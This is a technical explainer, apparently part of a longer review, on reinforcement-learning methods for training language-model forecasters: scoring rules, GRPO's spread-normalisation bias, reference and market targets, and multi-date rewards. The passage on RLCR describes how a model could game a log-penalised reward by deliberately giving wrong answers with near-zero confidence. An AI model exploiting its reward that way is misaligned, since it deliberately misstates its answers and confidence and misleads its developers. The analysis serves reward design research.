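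For real questions, Satopää and colleagues imagine a quantity Z that sums up every relevant signal, past and future, and suppose that the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster has an impression of it, X, built from the signals that reached them. Both quantities follow normal distributions, and Z has a variance of 1. Then

bias = average of X − average of Z

information = covariance of X and Z

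noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z.

The forecaster states the probability Φ(X/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them. Given many forecasts and outcomes, researchers can estimate bias, information and noise and convert them into contributions to the Brier score. Satopää and colleagues applied the method to a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, and found that training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters had helped mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of training designed to reduce bias.

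For the language models, the contributions are percentages of the method's estimate of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative contribution means that training made the component worse.

| Reward in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
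| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the gain under every rule. The trained models gave far more low forecasts than the untrained one, so a good part of what they learned was probably that most of the events would not happen. The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total gain, but the gain in information was nearly three times as large under the Brier reward as under the log reward, which reduced noise more.

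This contrast held up better than the ranking did. Over the three seeds, the Brier-trained models again had more information and more noise than the log-trained ones. Their areas under the ROC curve were identical on average, at 0.7395, which makes sense if the extra noise offsets the extra information. Combining several forecasts should remove some of the noise and so help the Brier version more. In the main runs, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier version's Brier score by 0.0038, to 0.1610, and the log version's by 0.0026, to 0.1627. The Brier reward might therefore suit users who can collect several answers per question, and the log reward those who act on a single answer. This evidence comes from one model and one set of questions, and the method's estimates depend on its assumption of normal distributions. Its totals also fall one to two percentage points short of the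 measured improvements.

### Bounded and unbounded penalties

Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) gives a more practical reason to choose the Brier score. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Separate research agents gathered background material for each question beforehand. The model then gave a probability distribution for when the event would next occur, and the forecast was the total probability it assigned to times before the date.

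The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a forecast of 100% for the actual outcome scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models in the comparison. The geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Always forecasting 18.8%, the frequency of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without the research material and the tools for building distributions, training added only 3 points.

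Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was more stable than with the log score. The proposed reason is that the Brier score stays between 0 and 1, so the updates vary less from one question to the next. The slopes of the two rules support this, since they show that a single surprise can dominate an update under the log score but not under the Brier score. If an event happens and the model gave it probability p, the slope of the log reward is 1/p, which is 100 for a forecast of 1% and 2 for a forecast of 50%. For the Brier reward, the slopes are 1.98 and 1.

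It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because Mantic gives no measurements for its log-score runs and the three-seed comparison by Turtel and colleagues is mixed. The log version's Brier scores varied less between runs than the Brier version's, but its log scores and calibration errors varied more. Clipping may have steadied the log version by limiting the penalty for a surprise. A bounded reward doesn't guarantee smooth progress either. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, uses one minus the Brier loss as the reward. On questions from prediction markets, GLM-5.3's reward rose from 0.795 to 0.848 over 128 updates, compared with 0.771 for always forecasting the training base rate. But it had reached 0.825 after 16 updates and then fallen to 0.806 by the 48th. Some of these swings may come from the small validation set of 256 questions.

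A bounded penalty has another advantage when a model also earns a point for naming the right answer, as in OpenForecaster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *RLCR*, a method that combines such a point with the Brier score. The guide warns that with a log penalty instead, a model could get a higher reward by giving wrong answers with confidence near zero. Suppose the best answer the model can find has a 50% chance of being right. Giving this answer with 50% confidence earns 0.5 on average for accuracy and loses 0.69 under the log score, a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The wrong answer earns more on average whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the Brier score, an honest answer with chance c of being right earns c² on average, so it always beats a deliberately wrong one.

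A bounded penalty prevents the trick only if it is small enough relative to the point awarded for accuracy. If the designers tripled the Brier penalty, it would still be bounded, but the trick would raise the expected reward whenever an answer had less than a two-thirds chance of being correct.

### How dividing by the spread shifts the target

GRPO was developed for tasks such as mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards keeps the updates at a similar size across questions. In forecasting, this division has a serious side effect, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) explains for yes-or-no questions.

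The four rollouts from the first section forecast a 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% chance that the share would rise. The true chance was 70%, and the reward was the negative Brier score. If the share rises, the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.079. If it falls, the standard deviation is 0.146, because the penalty for a wrong forecast grows faster as the forecast gets more confident. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a fall has only a little over half the weight, relative to a rise, that it would have without this division.

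| Final forecast | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 70% | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Without the division, the honest forecast of 70% receives the strongest reinforcement on average. With it, 80% does.

In general, let q be the true chance, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the group's rewards if the event happens and if it does not. After the division, the rewards for the first case carry a weight of q/σ₁ instead of q, and those for the second carry (1 − q)/σ₀ instead of 1 − q. The updates are then the same, apart from their overall size, as honest updates for an event whose true chance is

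q* = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀).

For the four rollouts this gives 81%. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for questions with any number of possible outcomes, in the limit of large groups. The target for outcome k becomes q(k)/σ(k), rescaled so the targets add up to 1. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ(k) to avoid dividing by zero.) The target is correct only if the standard deviation is the same whichever outcome occurs.

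Now suppose that training has gone well, the true chance is 0.8, and all the model's forecasts lie close to 0.8. Over such a narrow range the reward is almost a straight line, so its standard deviation is the slope times the spread of the forecasts. The slopes found earlier are 0.2w if the event happens and 0.8w, ignoring the sign, if it does not. The weight w and the spread cancel, leaving

q* = (0.8/0.2) / (0.8/0.2 + 0.2/0.8) = 4/4.25 ≈ 0.94.

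So a model that reaches the correct forecast does not stay there. Once its forecasts have moved to 0.94, the same calculation puts the target at 0.985, and after that at 0.996. In odds, the new target is always the model's current odds multiplied by the true odds. If the true odds are 4 to 1, the target is always four times the current odds, and the forecasts rise until they reach the highest value allowed. If the true chance is below 50%, they fall toward zero in the same way. Because w cancels, choosing a different smooth proper rule does not prevent this.

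When the forecasts in a group are close together, standard GRPO turns the Brier score, the log score and every other smooth proper rule into the same improper rule, absolute error. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each rollout an advantage proportional to how far its forecast is above the group's average if the event happens, or how far below if it does not. Absolute error would give the same advantages. As the first section showed, under absolute error the best forecast for anything more likely than not is 100%.

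If a model's early forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and the target is correct at first. Bereket and Leskovec show in simulations that the bias appears as the forecasts gather around the true probability, and then reinforces itself. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, the target can also become flatter than the true distribution, or move probability from one outcome to another. It becomes sharper if the more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Their proof assumes that the evidence the model sees is fixed, but in their system the model may read different articles in different rollouts.

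Subtracting the group's average does not cause this problem. It shifts every rollout's reward by the same amount, which does not favor one forecast over another. Because the average includes each rollout's own reward, the subtraction also multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts, or 7/8 for a group of eight. This factor is the same for every outcome, so the balance between outcomes does not change, and neither does the target.

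### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect in a setting where they knew the true chances. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, drew a true chance for each category at random, and drew the answers accordingly. In place of a language model, they used a table that selected one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category, and they rewarded it with the log score. With standard GRPO, the forecasts ended up at 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and at 1% for every category below it, as expected from the calculation with odds. The calibration error was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division.

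They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on questions about real biological experiments. Each question asked whether reducing one gene's activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in cells.

| Experiment | Calibration error, with and without division | Area under ROC curve, with and without | Accuracy, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
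| Simulated questions | 0.239 / 0.002 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 / 0.036 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.68 |

Accuracy, the proportion of forecasts on the right side of 50%, hardly changes, so a team that monitored only accuracy would miss the damage. Two other training algorithms that do not divide by the spread, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated forecasts, which suggests that the division is the cause. However, the gap in the gene experiments would have been smaller if the GRPO model had been stopped earlier. The researchers compared the models at the step where the others did best on validation questions, and by then the GRPO model's validation reward had long been falling.

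The drift toward 0% and 100% in the 2025 Polymarket experiment fits this pattern. Turtel and colleagues found that standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model trained with the division called the chance "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. We can't tell from these proportions alone which model was better calibrated, since some market questions really are close to certain. But it is a mistake under any proper scoring rule to forecast exactly zero for an event that is merely unlikely.

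Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test on news questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. In one experiment, they trained it with the Brier reward and with the log reward, each with and without the division. The test covered 230 events, many with more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

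| Reward in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Unusable answers with division | Unusable answers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division seems to have been worse than no training. Part of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, which count as 2, the worst possible score. The model trained with the division gave many more of them, and leaving them out reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. In the second row, both models rarely gave unusable answers, so the gap of 0.09 comes almost entirely from the forecasts.

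When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were usable in both versions, removing the division still significantly improved the Brier and log scores under either reward. The differences in how often the top-ranked outcome was correct could be due to chance (p = 0.10 and 0.11). The division mostly harmed calibration, making the forecasts too confident.

Without the division, a question with unusually large rewards produces an unusually large update. Turtel and colleagues point out that this is less of a worry with the Brier score, because its rewards are bounded. Ye and colleagues bound the log score by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when it is assigned to the actual outcome. Their version is not exactly proper. If an event has a true chance of 0.05%, stating 0% scores slightly better on average than stating the truth, because the penalty for being wrong is the same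 and the reward for being right is a little higher. The gain is only about 0.0005 per question, a far smaller distortion than the one the division causes.

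## Replacing a single noisy outcome with a steadier target

Without the division by the spread, the log and Brier rewards favor honest forecasts on average, but a worse forecast can still earn a higher reward on a single outcome. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) compares the log scores of two forecasts, the true distribution and an overconfident one, on 250 outcomes drawn from the true distribution. The overconfident forecast scored higher 60% of the time, but the true one scored 1.16 nats (natural-log units) higher on average. This means the true forecast gave the actual outcomes about 3.2 times as much probability density, as a geometric average.

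Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution, and an overconfident forecaster gets the center right but states half the true standard deviation. This forecaster outscores an honest one about half the time, by at most 0.69 nats, but loses by 5.3 nats when the outcome lands two standard deviations from the center. Because of these larger losses, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 nats higher per outcome on average.

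If two rollouts on the same question submitted Mantic's two forecasts, GRPO would reinforce the overconfident one more often than not. Training would have to rely on rarer but larger corrections in the other direction. Smaller updates help because luck then averages out over more questions, but this requires enough questions. Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026. Removing duplicates left 304,000, dropping sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600, and dropping low-quality questions left 3,900.

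### Mixing the outcome with a reference forecast

Mantic generates more questions, and it also makes the reward less noisy. It runs an ensemble of leading models on each training question, with the same research tools as the model in training, and uses the result as a reference forecast. The reward mixes the log score on the outcome with the expected log score under the reference. If λ is the weight on the outcome, p the forecast and y the outcome, then

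reward = λ · log p(y) + (1 − λ) · average of log p(Y), with Y drawn from the reference.

The second term is the score the forecast would earn on average if the reference were exactly right. It does not depend on the actual outcome, so it adds no noise. In the normal distribution example, with a correct reference and a λ of 0.5, the overconfident forecast would never score higher than the correct one, because its largest possible gain from the outcome, 0.69, is smaller than its certain loss of 0.81 under the reference. But a reference can be overconfident too. If its standard deviation were less than about 68% of the true one, the second term would favor the overconfident forecast.

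For a yes-or-no question with a true chance q and a reference forecast m, the expected reward is

λ[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] + (1 − λ)[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)]

= t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p), where t = λq + (1 − λ)m.

This is the expected log score for an event with a chance of t, so the best report is t, a mixture of the true chance and the reference. The same is true of the Brier score and every other strictly proper rule. With a true chance of 0.8, a reference of 0.7 and a λ of 0.5, the best report is 0.75.

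In return for this bias, the reward is much less noisy. Halving the weight on the outcome cuts its contribution to the variance of the reward to a quarter. The noise has to be compared with the average push on the forecast, because halving the entire reward would reduce the variance just as much without helping. Suppose the model's current forecast is 50%. With the outcome alone, the average push is proportional to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and its standard deviation from one question to the next is 0.4. With the mixture, the average push is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so training needs only about a third as many questions to find the right direction. Once the forecast reaches 75%, however, the average upward push from the outcomes cancels the downward push from the reference, and more training will not move the forecast to 80%.

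How much weight the outcome deserves therefore depends on how many questions there are to learn from. Imagine n questions that look alike to the model, each with a true chance q, and a reference that is off by d on all of them. The forecast that earns the most reward on these questions is λ times the observed frequency plus (1 − λ) times the reference. Its expected squared error is

λ²q(1 − q)/n + (1 − λ)²d²,

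which is smallest when λ = d² / (d² + q(1 − q)/n). For a true chance of 80% and a reference of 70%, the typical errors are as follows, in percentage points.

| Similar questions | Best weight on the outcome | Error with outcomes alone | Error with the reference alone | Error with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 40 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.0 |

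A trainer cannot set λ this way in practice because d is unknown. But the calculation suggests relying on the reference when similar questions are rare and shifting weight to the outcomes as they accumulate.

### Mantic's agent

Mantic used the mixed reward to train Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. The model has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines, 2026). In Mantic's earlier experiment, separate agents did the research before training began. In this one, each rollout includes both the research and the forecast, so the model searches for information, runs code and submits a probability distribution.

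The training questions come from a pool of 45,000, mostly about quantities, that language models generated from the news. One asks how many vessels remain in the Persian Gulf, according to the latest figure Japan's Foreign Ministry has reported by June 30, 2026. The research tools return only information that was available when the question was asked. Mantic stores this material itself, including 1.32 terabytes of past versions of Wikipedia pages, because fetching it from outside services during training would have taken about nine years.

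The test used 200 numerical questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and Mantic's own platform, all dated after the model's knowledge cutoff of September 15, 2026. The trained agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, and cost a fifteenth as much per forecast. Training on generated questions also improved the agent's scores on questions from the public platforms. As a demonstration, Mantic used the agent to make 100,000 forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings per share for the companies in the S&P 500, under 50 economic and political scenarios.

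These results depend on the questions, the tools and the reward together, so they do not show how much the reference forecast contributed. Matching one leading model also does not show that the agent can beat an ensemble of them. With only 200 questions, the test could miss a modest difference in accuracy.

### Past win rates instead of the game's result

American football has a long record of similar situations, which news questions lack. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, train a 7-billion-parameter language model to forecast a team's chance of winning while a National Football League game is in progress. Rewarding each forecast with the game's final result failed. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a single result and the damage that training did to the model's written reasoning. The noise is worse than the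 number of forecasts suggests because all the plays in a game share one result, so a single upset counts against every sensible forecast made during that game.

They replace the single outcome with the win rate of past teams in a similar game state. Suppose 200 earlier teams had been four points ahead with six minutes left, and 140 of them had won. The model would then get the highest reward for predicting a 70% chance of winning, whether or not this team wins. If the 200 games are independent, the standard error of the win rate is about 3 percentage points, whereas a single result has a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. The win rate is also available immediately, before the game ends.

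Xu and colleagues point out that some noise remains because each group of similar states contains a limited number of games. Broader groups reduce this noise but combine situations with different chances. The target also ignores anything that the definition of a game state omits. If it omits injuries, a model that lowers its forecast after the quarterback is hurt will lose reward, even though the lower forecast is better. *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* (2024) explains that win probability cannot be observed, so there is no exact answer to check the target against. Singh and colleagues use the betting market as their benchmark.

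They deal separately with the damaged reasoning, which ordinary training rewards along with a lucky forecast. In one version of their method, the model states a probability without reasoning first. In the other, it still reasons, but a gradient mask excludes the reasoning tokens when the update is calculated, so only the forecast tokens change the weights. With the mask, the forecast still followed from the reasoning, which was no longer the case after ordinary training.

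The version without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general model with no special training. But its Brier score only matched those of the general model and a tabular estimator, a conventional statistical method. The market's score was slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live game information that the other forecasters lacked.

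The decomposition in the first section implies that a model with better calibration but the same Brier score is worse at discrimination. The trained model therefore seems to have learned how often teams in a given position win, which is what it was rewarded for, but not how to tell games apart better than the general model does. The tie with the tabular estimator also suggests that a language model adds little when all the useful information fits in a table.

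The method is harder to apply to news. Lee and colleagues list noisy outcomes and the scarcity of similar events among the main obstacles to training forecasters. A particular peace negotiation, for example, doesn't have 200 similar precedents from which to calculate a success rate. The gradient mask would also be a poor fit for an agent like Mantic's, because the agent has to learn how to do research as well as what probability to state at the end.

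### Market prices as targets

A prediction market supplies a graded target even for an event with no close precedent. The Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* compares graded targets with single outcomes, starting with an artificial task that uses a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and school math problems with known answers between 25 and 75. One version of the reward depends on the squared distance from the correct answer. Another treats the correct answer as a percentage chance and draws the target at random, so an answer of 70 becomes a target of 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A third rewards only the correct format.

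After 512 problems, the model trained on the correct answers solved about 75% of them. The model trained only on format solved about 67.5%, and the models trained on coin flips averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. At this scale, training on noisy outcomes was usually worse than training with no information about the answer. However, the experiment used GRPO with the division by the spread, which distorts the target when outcomes are random but not when the correct answer is given. According to a note added to the thesis in October 2026, this weakens its results for outcome-based training. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from noise alone.

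The main experiment rewards the model for matching the current price on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. If the price is m, the reward for a forecast p is m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p). This is Mantic's reward with the market as the reference and no weight on the outcome, so training can start before the questions resolve. Each model reads a short news summary and sees each question once. The scores below are averages measured against market prices, with standard deviations. Higher scores are better.

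| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 ± 0.02 | −0.42 ± 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 ± 0.04 | −0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 ± 0.15 | −0.41 ± 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no training | −0.62 ± 0.10 | |

Always answering 50% scores −0.69 on this scale whatever the prices are. The untrained Qwen models did worse than that and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only slightly better, so these were weak baselines. The trained models beat them after a few hours of training on a single processor. The largest model did no better than the smallest, and the thesis suggests that the short summaries limited all of them. In one case, a summary wrongly indicated that strikes had broken a ceasefire between Israel and Iran under the market's rules, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6 cents on the dollar.

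In the thesis, models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. That run also used different questions and gave the models a Wikipedia search tool instead of the summaries, so noise is not the only possible cause. Turtel and colleagues' models did learn from outcomes, but their training used more questions and removed the division by the spread.

The table also measures only how well the models imitate the market, not how well they forecast events. One developer who trained models on both targets found prices easier to train on, but the models trained on them improved quickly only on heavily traded questions and did poorly on other kinds. The developer thinks this is because popular markets attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find somebody else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself. This is an informal report without a controlled comparison,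 but it is plausible, because there is no such forecast to find for a question that few people have discussed.

Prices can also be systematically wrong. On Kalshi's sports markets, prices match the frequency of outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life, but in the last ten minutes before settlement, favorites win more often than their prices imply. A model trained on those late prices would learn to be too cautious.

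### When a model can surpass its reference

Giving the outcome any weight moves the target closer to the truth than the reference is. In the earlier example, a forecast of 75% halves the reference's error and cuts the expected extra Brier loss from 0.01 to 0.0025. To benefit, the model has to recognize from the evidence which kinds of questions the reference gets wrong. If the reference is wrong because it missed an article, the model also has to find that article.

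Even with no weight on outcomes, a model can surpass its reference if the reference's errors are random, because training removes errors that the model cannot predict. Suppose a market prices half of a set of similar questions at 70 cents and the other half at 90 cents, and the true chance is always 80%. A model that cannot tell the two halves apart will learn to forecast 80%, which is more accurate than either price. If the market instead prices every question at 70 cents, the model will learn to forecast 70%, because it can predict the error and training teaches it to copy it.

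Only outcomes can show whether a model has succeeded. If a reference forecast is the standard for scoring, no forecaster can score better than the reference, and a model that corrects the reference's mistakes scores worse. Scoring forecasters only against one another raises a similar problem.

A model can be useful even if it is less accurate than its reference. *AIA Forecaster* (Bridgewater AIA Labs, 2025) reports that the lab's system was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. Suppose a market's typical error is 10 percentage points, a model's is 14, and the errors are uncorrelated. Giving the market two thirds of the weight reduces the typical error to about 8 points. The benefit shrinks as the correlation between the errors rises, and disappears when it reaches about 0.7.

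Training toward a reference is likely to increase that correlation. Mantic's earlier model, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, was trained on outcomes alone. It was only slightly more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but its forecasts differed enough from those of other leading models that it filled two of the five places in the best ensemble Mantic found. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 filled one each. If Mantic had trained it toward those three models' combined forecasts, it would probably have added less to the ensemble.

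## Scoring the same forecast on several dates

In AlphaBet (October 2026), Ye and colleagues get more training from each question by having one language model research and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves. They score every forecast against the final outcome. When a question stays open for two months, forecasting it in the last week is a different problem from forecasting it in the first, because the evidence has changed.

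### One outcome, several rewards

On each date, the model can search news published up to then, read articles and run Python code. It then assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The reward is the negative Brier score summed over outcomes, which ranges from −2 to 0, minus penalties for malformed answers and calls to nonexistent tools.

Suppose the model forecasts 50%, 60% and 80% on three dates and the event happens. The rewards are −0.50, −0.32 and −0.08. The 50% forecast gets the lowest reward, although it may have been the best anyone could make at the time. AlphaBet therefore compares each forecast only with 15 other rollouts for the same question and date. It uses GRPO but does not divide by the spread of scores.

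Honest reporting is still optimal on every date, because the expected reward depends on the chance of the event given the information available to the model on that date. The best forecast can therefore be 50% in March and 80% in May, even though both are scored against the same "yes". But because forecasts of the same event share one outcome, adding more of them does not average out the luck in that outcome. The 3,965 event-date tasks in the training data come from only 1,028 events.

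The events come from Polymarket, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The base model, GLM-4.5-Air, came out in July 2025, so it cannot have memorized the outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the news archive is built and the environment that supplies the questions. An event with n usable days gets about √n forecast dates, with at least three and at most ten. The selection favors days when the market price moved or more news appeared.

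In one version of AlphaBet, the model starts afresh on each date. In the other, it keeps a notebook with its current probabilities, the evidence for them and the open questions. Only the notebook carries over to the next date, not the earlier conversation.

### Missed evidence and misjudged evidence

An agent that does its own research can score worse by failing to find an article or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the articles it has. Ye and colleagues separate these losses using three forecasts for each date: the best forecast the whole archive would support, the best forecast from what the agent found, and the forecast the agent gave. The information gap is the expected loss from finding too little, and the reporting gap is the expected loss from misjudging what was found. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the two gaps add up to the agent's total shortfall.

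For example, suppose the archive contains an article that puts the chance of an event at 90% in half of all cases and at 50% in the other half. An agent that misses the article cannot tell these cases apart, so its best forecast is 70%. Suppose it reports 80% instead. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, the information gap is then 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. The total of 0.05 equals the average of 0.1² and 0.3², the squared distances between 80% and the two forecasts the archive supports.

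To measure the two kinds of improvement, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent found before and after training. They gave each set to several models that could not search. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
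| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Better articles lowered the score by 0.011 to 0.016, even for models that had no part in the training. Better use of the same articles lowered it by about 0.06, and more than half of that improvement also appears when there are no articles. Giving every outcome equal probability would score 0.771. Without articles, the untrained model does worse than that, and AlphaBet does about the same. Training probably taught the model to be less confident when it knows little, as well as to read more carefully.

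### Results, and the value of extra dates

The main test covers 230 later Polymarket events, which form 797 event-date pairs. A second test uses 343 questions, each with one forecast date, from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark.

| Forecaster | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier, FutureX | Accuracy, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
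| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Trained on several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |
| Trained on several dates, no notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Ye and colleagues also trained the same base model with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies a fixed set of articles instead of letting the model search. That version scored 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than the untrained model. When it could search during the test, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, so gathering less evidence may have offset its gains in judgment.

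The market remains well ahead. Its prices gave the actual outcomes about 1.5 times the probability that AlphaBet did, as a geometric average. *Forecast-Dojo* reports a Brier score of 0.498 for the market and 0.546 for the best of 12 general models. This gap may understate the market's lead, because the benchmark drops events where the market was nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Such a filter keeps events where the market was nearly certain and wrong. Applied strictly to 100 events correctly priced at 98 cents, it would remove about 98 and keep the two that turned out the other way. A model trained on the remaining events would learn to assign too low a probability to outcomes that are nearly certain.

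The single-date version trains on the same 1,028 events, but with one fixed date for each. These dates are spread evenly over early, middle and late stages. Both versions process the same number of tasks per training step, so by any given step they have used each outcome about equally often, but the multi-date version has used it with more varied evidence. The multi-date version's Brier score was better by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before an event closed, and this advantage shrank steadily to 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days. On FutureX the advantage was 0.012, which is small relative to the uncertainty. The comparison shows that reusing an outcome with different evidence works better than reusing it with the same evidence, but not that extra dates are as good as extra events.

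The notebook did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because each date's reward affects only the text the model wrote on that date. If the model notes in March that a court will rule on May 14, and this leads to a better forecast in May, the May text gets all the credit. Adding later rewards to the March reward would credit the note, but the March reward would then also depend on luck in several later forecasts. Ye and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Missing credit may not fully explain the result, though. In *Forecast-Dojo*, where the models were not trained to use the notebook, it improved the Brier scores of only six of the 12 models, but it cut research costs by a median of 24%.

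### Averaging scores over a question's life

Human forecasting tournaments usually let a forecast stand until the forecaster changes it, compute a Brier score for every day the question is open, and average the daily scores. Good Judgment Open does this and also compares each day's score with the median participant's score for that day, so nobody gains by waiting until the question becomes easy.

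Daily averaging rewards prompt updating. Suppose a question runs for 100 days, and on day 40 news raises the true chance from 50% to 80%. A forecaster who stays at 50% incurs an expected penalty of 0.09 on each of the remaining 60 days, which adds 0.054 to the final average. If the same news arrives with two days left, ignoring it adds only 0.002. A forecaster with limited time should therefore concentrate on questions with a long time to run.

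Questions that close early break the rule's properness. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within 100 days, and the only likely occasion is a party vote on day 20, with a 20% chance. If the minister resigns, the question closes and the average covers 20 days. Otherwise it covers 100 days, and the forecaster can safely say 0% for the last 80 of them. A forecast of p over the first 20 days then has an expected loss of

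0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8 × (20/100)p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.56. The forecaster believes 20% but does best by saying 56%, because the early forecasts count five times as much if the minister resigns. Dividing by the planned 100 days in both cases would make 20% the best report again.

AlphaBet gives every event-date task the same weight, but its choice of dates can produce a milder version of this bias, though only for questions that can close early. The square-root rule selects four dates from 20 usable days (one in five) but ten from 100 (one in ten). If the minister question followed this schedule, a resignation would double the weight of each early day, and the early forecast with the best expected score would be 33%.

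### Learning from the next forecast

Both AlphaBet and the tournaments can reward a forecast only after the final outcome is known. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead trains each forecast toward the next one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of forecasting whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

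Suppose the forecasts on three dates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and each correction moves a forecast 10% of the way to its target. In ordinary training, the target for all three is the outcome, 1 or 0. In the simplest TD method, the target is 0.6 for the first forecast, 0.8 for the second, and the outcome for the last.

| Forecast | Outcome training, if yes | Outcome training, if no | TD, if yes | TD, if no |
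|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | +0.02 | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

The TD corrections to the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 don't depend on the outcome, so they can be made before the question resolves. The outcome still affects early forecasts indirectly. After a "no", the model will forecast less than 0.8 in similar situations, and that lower forecast becomes the target for the ones before it.

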